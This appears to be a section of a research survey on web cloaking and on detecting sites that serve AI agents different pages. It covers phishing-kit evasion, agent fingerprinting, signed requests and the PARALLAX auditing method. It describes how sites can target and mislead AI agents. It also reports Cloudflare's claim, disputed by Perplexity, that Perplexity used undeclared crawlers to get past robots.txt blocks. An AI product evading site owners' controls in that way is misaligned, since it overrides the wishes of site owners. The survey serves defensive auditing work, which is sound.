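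Three of the cloaking packages used copies of the same subscription list of IP addresses, which cost $350 a year and contained 54,166 addresses, mostly of search engine crawlers. Its publisher updated it twice a day. Subscribers could report visitors' addresses to the publisher, so a crawler that one site noticed could soon be on every subscriber's list. A fourth package had a fixed list of more than 51 million addresses belonging to 122 organisations and individuals, including 30 security companies, cloud providers and MIT's entire network. The two lists had only two blocks of addresses in common, both Google's. Invernizzi and colleagues inferred that the first list was for deceiving search engines and the second for avoiding security researchers.

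The 24-hour rule makes auditing especially difficult. An auditor has to fetch a page several times to measure how much it changes by itself, but a site with this rule shows the scam only on the first visit from each IP address. Later fetches from that address get the harmless page, and the difference looks like ordinary page variation. Avoiding this requires many addresses.

Criminals have kept using most of these signals. In *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild*, Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues (2026) studied 1,300 phishing kits collected between 2020 and 2023. Phishing sites imitate a bank or another trusted organisation to steal passwords, and a kit is a ready-made package for setting one up. About 46% of the kits blocked visitors from listed addresses, and 439 (33.8%) checked the User-Agent string. Some turned away any visitor whose internet provider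 had "University" in its name. Many of the lists looked copied, and 126 kits contained an identical set of blocking files. However, 284 kits (21.8%) had no defence, so even a crude crawler would have seen the phishing page.

### Eleven client profiles

To get past the commercial packages, Invernizzi and colleagues loaded each page with 11 client profiles. This is multi-vantage fetching: an auditor requests the same page from several networks, with several kinds of browser, and compares the results. Their profiles fell into three groups:

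- Three used Googlebot's name and sent requests from Google's own network, which the team could use by agreement with the company.
- Six used Chrome's name from Google's cloud service. Half of them arrived by way of a search page, and two were bare programs that ran no scripts.
- Two imitated real people as closely as possible, one with desktop Chrome on a researcher's home connection and one with mobile Chrome on an American phone network. Both arrived from a search page and clicked on things.

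To imitate a visit from a search, the crawler loaded a Google results page, added a link and clicked on it, much as Wang and Ma's scanner had done. It also needed plausible search terms. For pages from search results, it first fetched the page as Googlebot and used the three most frequent words, because spammers stuff the page with terms that victims are likely to search for.

An auditor with several profiles can work out which signal a site uses if some pairs of profiles differ in only one respect. Desktop Chrome in the cloud and desktop Chrome at home differed only in their network, and other pairs differed only in whether they sent a Referer header. The Googlebot profiles were less informative because their name and network changed together, as in Wu and Davison's first study.

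What a site shows can also depend on the visitor's location and the time of the visit. One site in their study looked like an unused domain to visitors outside the United States, but greeted those inside by the name of their internet provider. *Stargazer* (Fujii, 2023) describes long-term monitoring from several regions to catch malicious sites that vary their responses in these ways.

### Comparing 33 copies

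The crawler fetched each page three times with every profile, which made 33 copies. Invernizzi and colleagues then compared every pair of profiles in several ways:

1. *Text and code.* They reduced each copy to a 64-bit signature computed from overlapping strings of four characters. The more bits that differ, the less the copies have in common.
2. *Layout.* They compared the embedded images and the elements that divide the page into blocks.
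3. *Screenshots.* They counted the pixels that differed.
4. *Network requests.* They compared the redirects, errors and additional files that each visit produced.
5. *Topics.* One program extracted up to ten topics from the text, and a neural network did the same for the screenshot. This could reveal a page that had switched to selling medicines even if its layout stayed the same.

For layout, requests and topics, they used the formula

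D = 1 − (items in both copies) ÷ (items in either copy).

Suppose Googlebot's copy has 8 images and the browser's has 12, and 5 appear in both. The two copies contain 15 different images, so the difference D is 1 − 5/15, or about 0.67. The team divided each difference by the page's own variation, which is the average difference among the three copies that one profile received. If that variation is 0.05, the ratio is about 13, which suggests cloaking. On a busy news site with a variation of 0.5, the same difference gives a ratio of only 1.3.

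The team gave these measurements to a classifier instead of setting thresholds by hand. They also gave it a few facts about the whole set of visits, such as how many different domains the 33 visits ended on. The classifier was a large collection of decision trees, trained on labelled examples to separate cloaking from ordinary differences, including the smaller pages that many sites make for phones.

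### What the accuracy figure means

On 94,946 labelled addresses, the classifier was right 95.5% of the time. It wrongly flagged 0.9% of the legitimate addresses and missed 18% of the cloaked ones. The 95.5% accuracy obscures the missed cloaking because 79% of the addresses were legitimate, so a program that never reported cloaking would have been right 79% of the time.

Some of the errors came from the labels. The classifier missed several shops labeled as cloaked, but these had closed or did not cloak. A few popular sites carried cloaked advertisements, apparently without their operators' knowledge. Other errors came from the crawl. Invernizzi and colleagues set no time limit on the 33 visits, so some pages changed between visits. Cloudflare's protection service also blocked some visits with a "checking your browser" page, which the classifier mistook for cloaking. An auditor of AI agents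 would probably see many more such pages.

The most useful single clue was a script that redirected the visitor to another domain. It appeared on 41.8% of the cloaked addresses and 0.62% of the legitimate ones. When the classifier used only one kind of comparison, it missed the fewest cloaked pages with page structure. Yet removing page structure from the full set hurt performance least, presumably because the other measurements captured much of the same information. Removing the screenshot comparison caused the most misses.

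The team also removed profiles one at a time to see which ones the classifier needed. It still performed acceptably without the phone on a mobile network, but further cuts doubled the share of cloaked pages it missed. False alarms stayed fairly low even with only Googlebot, a desktop browser and a mobile browser, all on Google's or cloud networks. The team considered these three the minimum for a working detector, since any simpler set also doubled the false alarms. The home connection therefore helped mainly to find cloaking that these three profiles missed.

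The choice of training examples limits all these results. Every cloaked example came from one collection of shops selling counterfeit luxury goods, which an earlier study had gathered because they cloaked against Google's crawler. The legitimate examples were a random sample from a list of the million most popular websites, and the team assumed none of them cloaked. The classifier may therefore have learned partly to recognise counterfeit shops and their redirects. It also learned to treat whatever popular sites commonly do as harmless, so if those sites began giving AI agents different pages, a classifier trained this way could learn to treat that as harmless too.

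The team also tried sorting pages into groups without labeled examples. This method performed much worse, finding 61% of the cloaked addresses and wrongly flagging 9.7% of the legitimate ones. An auditor studying a new kind of cloaking starts nearer to those figures, because nobody has collected examples of it yet.

### Search results and advertisements

Invernizzi and colleagues then ran the classifier on 135,577 unlabelled addresses, which they gathered using search terms and advertising keywords that attract fraud. The classifier flagged 11.7% of the top 100 search results for luxury brands and 4.9% of the advertisements for weight-loss products and popular mobile apps. These rates can't be generalised to the web as a whole, and they exclude pages that Google's defences had already removed.

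If the classifier made errors at the same rate here as on the labelled addresses, about one in six flagged advertisements was a false alarm. It would have missed about as many cloaked ones, so 4.9% could still be roughly right. By the same calculation, the true figure for the search results would be about 13%. The error rate for the advertisements is less certain because, unlike the search results, they did not come from the same trade as the training examples.

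The team also estimated how often cloaked pages depended on particular checks:

| Check | Search results | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Runs scripts | 22.4% | 49.6% |
| Has Google's name or address | 14.3% | 20.7% |
| Has clicked on the page | 10.6% | 18.0% |
| Has a Referer | 6.1% | 5.4% |
| Is a mobile device | 4.9% | 8.5% |

In their conference slides, Invernizzi and colleagues concluded that checks of the address, name and Referer accounted for only about a fifth of the cloaking. An auditor who varied only these three would have missed most of it.

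Earlier detectors would also have struggled with the way sites delivered the hidden content. About 61% of the cloaked advertisements changed the page without redirecting the visitor, so a detector that compared final addresses would have missed them. In search results, about one cloaked page in seven involved an error message, and Dagger would have discarded all of those.

Invernizzi and colleagues expected cloaking software to improve and detection to require more resources. They suggested that real users' browsers, instead of simulated users, could eventually supply the second copy of a page.

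### When the browser makes the decision

In client-side cloaking, the server sends every visitor the same file, and a script in that file determines what to display. Because the attacker has to send the script to every visitor, researchers can run it.

Zhang, Oest and colleagues (2021), in *CrawlPhish*, did this for phishing sites. Suppose that a script shows a fake login form if the mouse moves and otherwise leaves the page blank. The script has two branches, and a browser normally follows only the one whose condition is met. CrawlPhish ignores the conditions and runs both, a technique called forced execution. It works as follows:

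1. Download a newly reported phishing page with all its scripts.
2. Load it normally and take a screenshot.
3. Run the scripts down every branch and take a screenshot after each, about 46 per site on average.
4. Compare each of these with the normal screenshot, ignoring blank ones. If any looks clearly different, count the site as cloaked.
5. Identify the type of cloaking from the structure of the code and the browser functions it uses.

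Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 4,000 phishing sites that they had labelled by hand, half of them cloaked. It missed 1.75% of the cloaked sites and wrongly flagged 1.45% of the others. Most of the misses came from scripts that had not finished within the 195-second time limit. An attacker who knew the method could exploit this by adding long loops before the branch that shows the phishing page.

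CrawlPhish found client-side cloaking on 35,067 (31.3%) of 112,005 phishing sites collected over 14 months in 2018 and 2019. The rate rose from 23.3% in 2018 to 33.7% in 2019. Part of this increase may be due to a change in the sites sampled, since the most imitated brand among cloaked sites was LinkedIn in 2018 and Apple in 2019. A few popular phishing kits could also have affected the rate, because a fifth of the distinct versions of the cloaking code accounted for three quarters of the cloaked sites.

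Of the cloaked sites, 57.6% required the visitor to do something, such as dismiss a pop-up, move the mouse or click on a fake CAPTCHA. Others checked cookies, the Referer or the browser's name. Some delayed the phishing page so that automated visitors might leave before it appeared, or showed it only on a random share of visits.

To test whether these tricks worked, Zhang and colleagues built 150 harmless imitations of PayPal phishing sites. They put a third behind a request to allow notifications, a third behind a fake CAPTCHA and a third behind a check for mouse movement. They reported all 150 to Google and five other organisations that handle phishing reports. After a week, Microsoft Edge had blocked 21 of the CAPTCHA sites because their scrambled code looked like malware, but no major browser had blocked any of the others. People had much less trouble. In a separate test with 879 online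 workers, everyone got past the mouse check and 98% got past the fake CAPTCHA, though only 43% allowed notifications.

Forced execution can reveal only what has already reached the browser. If a script sends its results to the server, and the server uses them to choose which page to send, a page it withholds stays hidden. Zhang and colleagues saw no sign of this technique in their data, but Wang and Ma had already found spammers using a version of it in 2006.

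The CrawlPhish figures are also getting old. In *Characterizing Phishing Pages by JavaScript Capabilities*, Nahapetyan, Khare and colleagues (2025) sorted 434,050 pages collected between August 2023 and January 2025 into 11,377 groups by the browser functions their scripts used. Fewer than 1% of the groups called the functions for pop-ups or mouse detection, while about 80% read basic traits such as the browser's name or the Referer. The 80% figure is not a cloaking rate, because a script may read those traits for other reasons, such as stealing a victim's browser fingerprint along with the password.

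In a less common check, found in 504 of the groups, scripts used an outside service to look up the visitor's network address. One such script redirected visitors from hosting companies, content delivery networks and educational networks, which caught Nahapetyan and colleagues because they were crawling from a university.

### Letting a language model choose the profile

Even simple filters can protect a phishing site if security crawlers use only a few profiles. In *PhishFarm*, Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2019) set up 2,380 test sites and reported them to anti-phishing organisations. Filtering visitors by location, device or JavaScript support made browsers more than 55% less likely to block a site. A crawler could try more profiles, but the number of combinations grows quickly. In *PhishParrot*, Nakano, Koide and Chiba (2025) list 17 combinations of browser and operating system, ten countries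 and three types of network. Together these make 510 profiles, before considering clicks or the time of day.

PhishParrot uses a language model to choose one of them. It works in four steps:

1. It visits the suspicious address once in a plain way and records the page, the server's responses and details of the domain, such as who registered it and when.
2. It searches a database of earlier visits for similar cases. The database began with 624 visits that had reached a phishing page and 1,223 that had not, as judged by three security engineers. PhishParrot selects five successes and five failures.
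3. It gives these cases to a language model, which infers whom the attacker is probably targeting and proposes request headers, a country and a type of network.
4. It visits the page again with that profile and passes the result to a phishing detector.

The approach relies on attackers reusing their kits. If a fake delivery notice appeared only to Japanese home users last week, a new site with a similar registration and the same misleading error page may also show its fake content only to those users.

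Nakano and colleagues tested PhishParrot on 32,487 suspicious addresses over 21 days in March 2025. They combined it with three phishing detectors and compared it with two simpler crawlers. One always used Chrome on Linux from an American cloud service, and the other picked one of the 510 profiles at random. When PhishParrot used GPT-4o mini to choose profiles, the detectors were right 85% to 93% of the time, compared with 51% to 59% for the cloud crawler and 52% to 64% for the random profiles. The language model chose 91 different profiles, most often Chrome on Windows from a Japanese home connection.

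Better disguises probably account for only part of this gain. An innocent site has no phishing page to hide, so a change of profile should barely affect how a detector classifies it. Yet the best of the three detectors correctly classified only 52% of the innocent addresses with the cloud crawler, compared with 90% with PhishParrot. Nakano and colleagues do not explain this improvement. The baseline was also very weak, since a program that labeled every address innocent would have been right 53% of the time.

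The labels used to score PhishParrot are uncertain too. Nakano and colleagues counted an address as phishing if at least five of the roughly 90 security products on VirusTotal flagged it as malicious within a week. A phishing site that hid from those products would have counted as harmless, and exposing it would have lowered PhishParrot's score. They also did not compare the language model's choices with a simple rule, such as trying the three most successful profiles in turn. The experiment shows that the whole system worked much better than a fixed cloud crawler, but not how much the language model contributed.

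### Passing for the target

All these systems except forced execution depend on the auditor passing for the kind of visitor the site targets. When the site targets people, this takes mostly money and effort. Invernizzi and colleagues used their own home connections and bought prepaid phone plans. When the disguise fails, an auditor can sometimes use the failure as evidence. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes a system that turns a "forbidden" error, or a redirect from a suspicious domain to a company's official site, into a rule for recognising phishing campaigns. This is reasonable for addresses already under suspicion, but ordinary websites refuse automated visitors for many legitimate reasons.

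The systems are also designed to detect deception aimed at people, so they treat the copy served to a crawler as the decoy and look for the one meant for a human visitor. All 17 of PhishParrot's browser combinations are ordinary ones, and its prompt instructs the language model to favour the settings of likely victims.

Agent-targeted cloaking reverses these roles. Anyone can now get the page meant for people by opening it at home. To get the page meant for agents, an auditor has to make the request look like it comes from an AI agent, and a site that checks IP addresses may accept the ChatGPT-User user agent only from OpenAI's network. Home connections, realistic clicks and mouse movements make the auditor look more like a person, and so less likely to be shown the agent page.

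## How can a website recognise an AI agent?

A website can recognise an AI agent by traits ranging from a name that anyone can copy to patterns of behaviour that appear only after the agent has clicked and typed for a while. An auditor who wants to see the page meant for agents needs to know which traits a site might check, because an audit can reveal only treatment that depends on traits the auditor reproduces.

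### Names and published addresses

The declared name is the easiest trait to read. The large companies' crawlers and on-demand fetchers usually declare one, but browsing agents often don't. Many of them run on Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is based on, and send the same User-Agent string as an ordinary browser.

A site can check the name an agent gives by comparing the request's network address with the vendor's published list. But Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that many agents run on rented cloud machines, so the addresses belong to the cloud platform and little ties them to the company that lists them. The lists also don't help identify agents that run on the user's own computer, such as the Claude for Chrome extension or Perplexity's Comet browser, because their requests come from the user's home or office connection.

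A vendor may also fetch pages from addresses it doesn't list. Cloudflare accused Perplexity of this in August 2025. In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues report that they set up new domains that no search engine had indexed, forbade all crawling in robots.txt, and blocked both of Perplexity's declared clients. When they asked Perplexity about the sites, it still described the content in detail.

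Corral and colleagues reported that a client posing as Chrome on a Mac had fetched the pages, using changing IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range. They estimated that this client made 3 to 6 million requests a day across the web, compared with 20 to 25 million from Perplexity's declared client, Perplexity-User.

Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused it with BrowserBase, a cloud browser service. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*, it said it used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. According to iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion*, it also argued that an assistant reading a page for a user is not a scraper.

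The reply casts doubt on Cloudflare's daily total but does not explain the test results. Even if BrowserBase fetched the test pages on Perplexity's behalf, Perplexity obtained them through a client that did not identify itself as Perplexity. An audit that requests pages under a vendor's declared name can therefore miss the page that the vendor's product used.

When Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and stopped, and no other client followed.

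### The TLS handshake and the headers

A browser opens an encrypted connection with a TLS handshake, in which it and the server agree on how to encrypt their messages. The browser's first message lists the encryption methods and optional features it supports. This list depends on the software, and the server receives it before any HTTP headers, including the one that names the browser. A widely used tool called JA4 condenses the list into a short code. If a simple script claims to be Chrome, its JA4 code often won't match Chrome's, so the server can tell that the claim is false.

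The handshake identifies the software but not who is operating it. An agent that drives the user's own copy of Chrome has Chrome's handshake. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) found that agents running locally mostly had the same handshake codes as browsers operated by people. ChatGPT Agent, which runs in the cloud, had a code that no other tool in the study produced.

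Headers can also help a website recognise an agent, because browsers automatically add several that automated clients omit or get wrong. *Whose Agent Are You* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents, running each 30 times on a test site. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents never sent the header that states a visitor's preferred languages. In 89% of its requests, the open-source agent Browser Use sent combinations of headers that a real browser would not produce.

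The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents had such similar handshakes and headers that a classifier using either one never identified Gemini correctly. Kang and colleagues suggest that the three may share infrastructure, but there is probably a simpler explanation. The study used Claude's computer-use tool, which lets the developer choose the browser, and the other two models may have been using the same one. If so, the results do not describe Claude for Chrome, which works inside the user's own browser. Two products that use the same model can look quite different to a site, so an auditor has to imitate a particular product.

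### What scripts can read from the browser

Once a page has loaded, its scripts can read properties such as the screen size, the installed fonts and the number of processor cores. Fayolle and colleagues collected these properties along with network addresses, handshakes and headers. They set up nine test servers with various defences, including robots.txt rules, CAPTCHAs and Cloudflare's free tools. They then tested twelve tools on these servers: three simple scrapers, three browser automation programs and six AI agents. For comparison, the researchers themselves also visited the sites.

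The study analysed 1,383 visits from January and February 2026. The traits of a single request distinguished every agent from human visitors and from the other agents, without any record of its behaviour. A classifier using all the traits identified the visitor correctly 99.3% of the time. Browser properties alone gave 93.1%, the network address 59.6% and the handshake 45.4%.

The IP address was a poor way to identify agents, partly because all the local tools used the same networks as the researchers. The address was also a weak clue for some cloud agents. The ordinary cloud versions of Browser Use and Skyvern each connected from about 35 different networks, and only 1% to 2% of their addresses belonged to hosting companies.

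Some tools have a stealth mode to hide automation, but it often made them easier to detect. Changing one trait can make it inconsistent with another. For example, the browser version in the header may differ from the one that scripts read. Browser Use and another agent, Crawl4AI, passed Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors without showing them a puzzle, but failed it with stealth mode on.

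A site can recognise an agent without blocking it. Claude for Chrome and the open-source agent OpenClaw, both running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model, got past every defence in the study even though their traits made them recognisable as agents. An auditor therefore can't assume that a site has mistaken an agent for a person just because it lets the agent in.

The study compared agents only with the researchers' own visits, made with Chrome and Firefox on two Linux computers, so it shows little about how often an ordinary person's browser would look like an agent's. Several tools also changed noticeably during the four-month project, so a fingerprint from early 2026 may no longer match.

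### What an agent does on the page

Behaviour is the hardest trait for an auditor to reproduce. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) recorded the behaviour of seven browsing agents: Atlas, ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Meta's Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent made 1,000 visits to a test website, where it booked a flight, shopped or posted in a forum. For comparison, 56 students did each task three times on their own computers. Scripts on the pages collected 418 browser features and 50 behavioural features.

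A classifier trained on 80% of the visits and tested on the rest had an F1 score of 0.82 using browser features alone, 0.999 using behaviour alone, and 1.00 using both. F1 combines precision and recall, and equals 1 when both are perfect.

Browser features did worse because several agents shared a browser fingerprint. On the same Mac, Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome looked identical, so the classifier labelled all three as Atlas. Their behaviour separated them:

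- *Mouse movement.* A person's pointer travels across the page, but every agent's pointer jumped straight to the place it clicked.
- *Typing.* ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted their text. Claude for Chrome normally filled in a field without pressing any keys. Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern did press keys, but on average only 1 to 10 milliseconds apart. People typed much more slowly and less evenly.
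- *Scrolling.* The agents moved the page in jumps. Skyvern and Manus often went directly to the element they needed, while most of the others moved down in stages.

The near-perfect scores apply only to tasks the classifier was trained on. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, its score using behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. With browser features added, the score stayed above 0.93. But the local agents ran on the same three computers in training and testing, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise those machines. Its only possible labels were seven agents and a group of students, so it would have mislabelled any unfamiliar agent.

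A site also has to wait for behaviour to accumulate. The classifier needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance using both kinds of feature. A site can't use behaviour to decide what to serve on the first request, though it could use it to change a later page.

Wang and colleagues also tested Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots. The controls fully stopped only Manus, probably because it identifies itself. The other six agents finished their tasks. Cloudflare also blocked some requests labelled ClaudeBot, Perplexity-User and ChatGPT-User, which the vendors' servers sent in addition to the agents' own browsing. One task can therefore reach a site through both a declared and an undeclared client, and the site could serve each a different page. The free controls mainly target known crawlers, so the result does not show how well Cloudflare's paid products detect browsing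 agents.

### Why the studies disagree about browser traits

The table shows the F1 scores for each kind of trait. The columns are only roughly comparable because each study tested different agents.

| Traits used | Wang and colleagues | Fayolle and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | – | 0.54 | – |
| TLS handshake | – | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| HTTP headers | – | – | 0.79 |
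| Browser properties | 0.82 | 0.93 | – |
| Timing of requests | – | – | 0.85 |
| Behaviour on the page | 0.999 | – | 1.00 |
| All traits measured | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Fayolle and colleagues found browser properties more useful, partly because they tested agents that were easier to tell apart. Their study did not include Atlas, which caused much of the confusion in *FP-Agent*, and several of their cloud agents had unusual settings. ChatGPT Agent reported 13 processor cores and a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels in both studies, and no other agent matched it in either.

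They also counted more traits as browser properties, including headers and permission settings. When these properties were not enough, they could add the handshake and address. They did not measure behaviour, so their results do not contradict the finding that behaviour works best for agents that share a browser.

Kang and colleagues' results support that finding. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents that were nearly identical on the network moved the mouse and typed differently enough for a classifier to tell them apart every time. But after only three requests, handshakes and headers were more useful than behaviour, and combining all the traits gave a score of just over 0.6.

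### Telling one model from another

A site may also be able to work out which language model an agent uses. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models question-answering tasks on Wikipedia and shopping tasks on Amazon. A script recorded their clicks, scrolls and keystrokes. All the models used the same harness, the software that connects a model to a browser, so differences in their actions came from the models.

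A classifier identified the model from this record alone with an average F1 of about 0.75, and scores for individual models ranged from 0.45 to 0.96. The best clue was timing, such as how long a model paused before acting. Random delays made the classifier less accurate, but retraining it on delayed visits restored most of its accuracy.

The classifier's average score was only 0.27 after ten recorded events, rising to 0.72 after a hundred, so an on-demand fetcher that requests a single page would produce too few events to be identified. The classifier also performed close to chance when the same models used a different harness, though training it on both harnesses restored most of its accuracy.

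Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that a site could use this method to mislead one model while showing nothing unusual to auditors who use another. They showed that the method can recognise which model is visiting, but did not look for sites that do this. They also assumed that the site already knew its visitor was an agent.

### Signed requests

All the methods so far except address checks involve some guesswork. Web Bot Auth, the protocol in Meunier and Major's draft, lets an agent prove its identity with a cryptographic signature. It works as follows:

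1. The company behind the agent creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key. The signature must cover at least the name of the site and the address of the public key, along with the times when the signature was created and expires.
3. The agent sends the signature in the request's headers and includes the address of the public key.
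4. The site fetches the public key, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature against it.

Nobody can create a new signature in the company's name without the private key. The check doesn't depend on the network address, so it also works for an agent on a home connection.

A valid signature shows only that someone with the company's key signed the request, not that the agent is harmless or that its user authorised the visit. A minimal signature covers the site but not the page requested, so anyone who intercepts it can reuse it across that site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours and lets agents sign more of the request. The signature doesn't cover the page the site sends back, so it can't show whether the agent received the same page a person would.

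Adoption is still partial. In September 2026, the document was a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. Fingerprint, which sells visitor identification, reports in *Web Bot Auth* that Cloudflare, AWS and Akamai support the protocol and that OpenAI, BrowserBase and Manus sign requests. It gives no figure for the share of agent traffic that is signed. A blog post, *web-bot-auth*, reports that Google is experimenting with signatures for its Google-Agent.

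Products from the same company can differ in whether they sign their requests. Corral and colleagues reported in 2025 that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was signing its requests, and Fayolle and colleagues saw its signature headers in 2026. Wang and colleagues list OpenAI's Atlas among the agents that do not take part in signing, along with Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern.

### The case for and against declaring identity

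Honest agents have good reasons to identify themselves. A site that wants to admit shopping assistants but block scrapers must tell them apart, and a signature prevents a scraper from impersonating a trusted agent. Identification also lets sites limit how many requests each company makes and trace bad behaviour to the company responsible. An agent that hides its identity may look like a scraper, and Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots after the 2025 tests.

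But a cloaking site can also use a signature as a reliable trigger for showing altered content. Meunier and Major's *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* includes "Providing different content to bots" in a table of uses for the protocol, which builds on Nottingham (2026). The different content may be harmless, such as a Markdown copy of the page. The protocol works equally well for a site that wants to mislead agents, because it makes the site less likely to show the altered page to a person or an investigator by mistake. Older cloaking software used lists of crawler addresses for the same purpose.

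A website may still recognise an agent that does not declare itself. Classifiers in the 2026 studies could recognise every agent tested, but they handled far fewer kinds of visitor than a public website does and would probably make more mistakes on one. A site that relies on signatures avoids most of those mistakes for agents that sign their requests.

An early proposal, the IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), would let bots authenticate without revealing which bot they are. This could stop a site from singling out one company's agent, but the site would presumably still know that the visitor was a bot.

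The main difficulty for auditors is that they can't forge an agent's signature. They can publish their own key and sign requests with it, but a site that alters pages only for ChatGPT Agent won't show them the altered version. To see it, they have to use ChatGPT Agent itself or get OpenAI's cooperation, much as Invernizzi and colleagues needed Google's permission to send requests from its network.

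## Does comparing an agent's copy with a browser's copy still work?

An auditor can't sign requests as ChatGPT Agent, but can still send ChatGPT's name and see how a site responds. Comparing that response with the page a browser gets works well for detecting treatment that depends on the name. The auditor has to measure how much the page changes on its own and keep everything else about the two requests the same. Chen and colleagues built the first large system to do this for AI agents, PARALLAX, and described it in November 2026. It compares the page a site sends to Chrome with the pages it sends to 15 other clients, most of which give a bot's name.

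### From checking access to checking content

Two earlier studies had visited thousands of sites under AI names, mainly to find out which sites refused them. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) first visited the 10,000 most popular sites with an automated browser that gave Chrome's usual name. They set aside the sites that blocked this visit, about 15%, and revisited the rest under two of Anthropic's names, ClaudeBot and anthropic-ai, changing nothing else. They counted a site as blocking the name if the status code or the length of the response differed significantly between visits, and checked by hand the cases in which only the length differed.

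Liu and colleagues used Anthropic's crawler names because the company did not publish its crawlers' IP addresses at the time, so sites had no list to check a false ClaudeBot against. Anthropic now publishes those addresses, as PPC Land reported in *Scanners posing as ClaudeBot hunt credential files from 824 addresses* (2026), so sites can detect auditors who use the name.

Comparing the lengths of the two copies can reveal a block page, but it is unreliable for detecting other changes. The false biography that SPLX showed to AI clients would have passed a length check if it had been about as long as the real one.

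Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, used a similar method on news and misinformation sites, with a second control visit after all the others. They dropped 25 sites that responded to the first control visit but failed the second. This kept sites that had gone offline from being counted as blocking AI agents, but it did not measure the method's false-alarm rate on the remaining sites.

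Hannak, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2017) measured noise in search results in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*. Each experiment included a control account that exactly duplicated another account. Both accounts made the same searches at the same time, so any difference between their results had to be noise. PARALLAX applies this idea to web pages by using an extra browser fetch as the duplicate.

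### Eighteen requests for one page

PARALLAX requests each page 18 times within one to two minutes. Chen and colleagues call this sequence a window:

1. Fetch the page as Chrome.
2. Fetch it as 15 other clients in random order, waiting two seconds between requests.
3. At a random point among those 15, fetch it as Chrome again. This is the control fetch.
4. Fetch it as Chrome a last time.

Eight of the 15 clients pose as AI clients: three on-demand fetchers, two AI search crawlers and three training crawlers. Two more pose as the ordinary search crawlers Googlebot and Bingbot. Another four are Firefox, an automated version of Chrome, a common programming tool and an invented research bot. These four help show whether a site reacts to AI agents in particular or to anything unusual. The last client identifies itself as Chrome but requests Markdown.

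In the main sweep, a simple program sends all 18 requests from a university network. Like most AI crawlers, it does not run scripts, but it copies Chrome's TLS handshake and headers. The requests differ only in their User-Agent string, except that the Markdown client keeps Chrome's string and changes the header that requests a format. If the site responds differently to ChatGPT-User than to Chrome, the software and the network can't be the reason.

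The first and last Chrome fetches keep PARALLAX from mistaking an update during the window for different treatment of an agent. If a news site adds a headline halfway through, a name tried early gets a page like the first browser copy, and a name tried late gets a page like the last one. PARALLAX compares each agent copy with the browser copy it resembles more, so the new headline doesn't count as a difference for either name.

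Wu and Davison alternated between a crawler's name and a browser's for the same reason. Checking 15 clients separately with their four-copy test would take 60 requests, but PARALLAX needs only 18 because all the clients share the same browser copies.

The four-copy test could measure how much the agent's version varies, but PARALLAX can't, because it fetches the page only once under each agent name. If a site altered the page at random on one in four of an agent's visits, a single fetch would miss the alteration three times out of four.

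PARALLAX checks for refusals before it compares any text, because block pages also contain text. It counts a name as refused if the site returns an error, a block page or a challenge page, or sends nothing within 25 seconds. It retries once after a network error or a sign that the server is overloaded. If any of the three Chrome fetches fails, PARALLAX discards the whole window. The results therefore exclude any site that refuses PARALLAX even when it uses Chrome's name.

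### Displacement and excess

PARALLAX uses two measures to decide whether a site has altered a page. *Displacement* measures how much of the main text differs, and *excess* measures how much text the site has added.

For displacement, PARALLAX reduces each copy to its main text, whether it arrived as HTML or Markdown, and lists every sequence of five consecutive words. The difference between two copies, d, follows the formula that Invernizzi and colleagues used for layouts:

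d = 1 − (sequences in both copies) ÷ (sequences in either copy).

This is 0 for identical texts and 1 for texts that share no sequence. Let A be the agent's copy, and let B<sub>1</sub> and B<sub>2</sub> be the first and last browser copies. Then

displacement = min[d(A, B<sub>1</sub>), d(A, B<sub>2</sub>)] − d(B<sub>1</sub>, B<sub>2</sub>).

The first term is the difference between the agent's copy and the more similar browser copy. The second is the page variation.

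Two invented pages show how the subtraction works. On a stable company page, the browser copies differ from each other by 0.04, and the agent's copy differs from the closer one by 0.28. Subtracting gives a displacement of 0.24, which is above the threshold of 0.05, so PARALLAX flags the page. On a busy news page, the browser copies differ by 0.30, and the agent's copy differs from the closer one by 0.31. The agent's copy differs more here than on the company page, but the displacement is only 0.01, so PARALLAX does not flag the page.

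The subtraction also makes cloaking harder to find on volatile pages. An agent's copy of the news page would have to differ from both browser copies by more than 0.35 before its displacement passed the threshold.

Chellapilla and Chickering, in *Improving Cloaking Detection Using Search Query Popularity and Monetizability*, divided the difference between the copies by the page's own variation instead of subtracting that variation. If the page did not vary, any difference, however small, produced an infinite score. With subtraction, a difference of 0.01 on such a page stays 0.01 and falls below the threshold.

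Excess counts the words in sentences that appear in the agent's copy but in neither browser copy. (Chen and colleagues count tokens, which here are roughly words.) It then subtracts the page's usual turnover:

excess = (words new to both browser copies) − ½ × (words B<sub>2</sub> adds to B<sub>1</sub> + words B<sub>1</sub> adds to B<sub>2</sub>).

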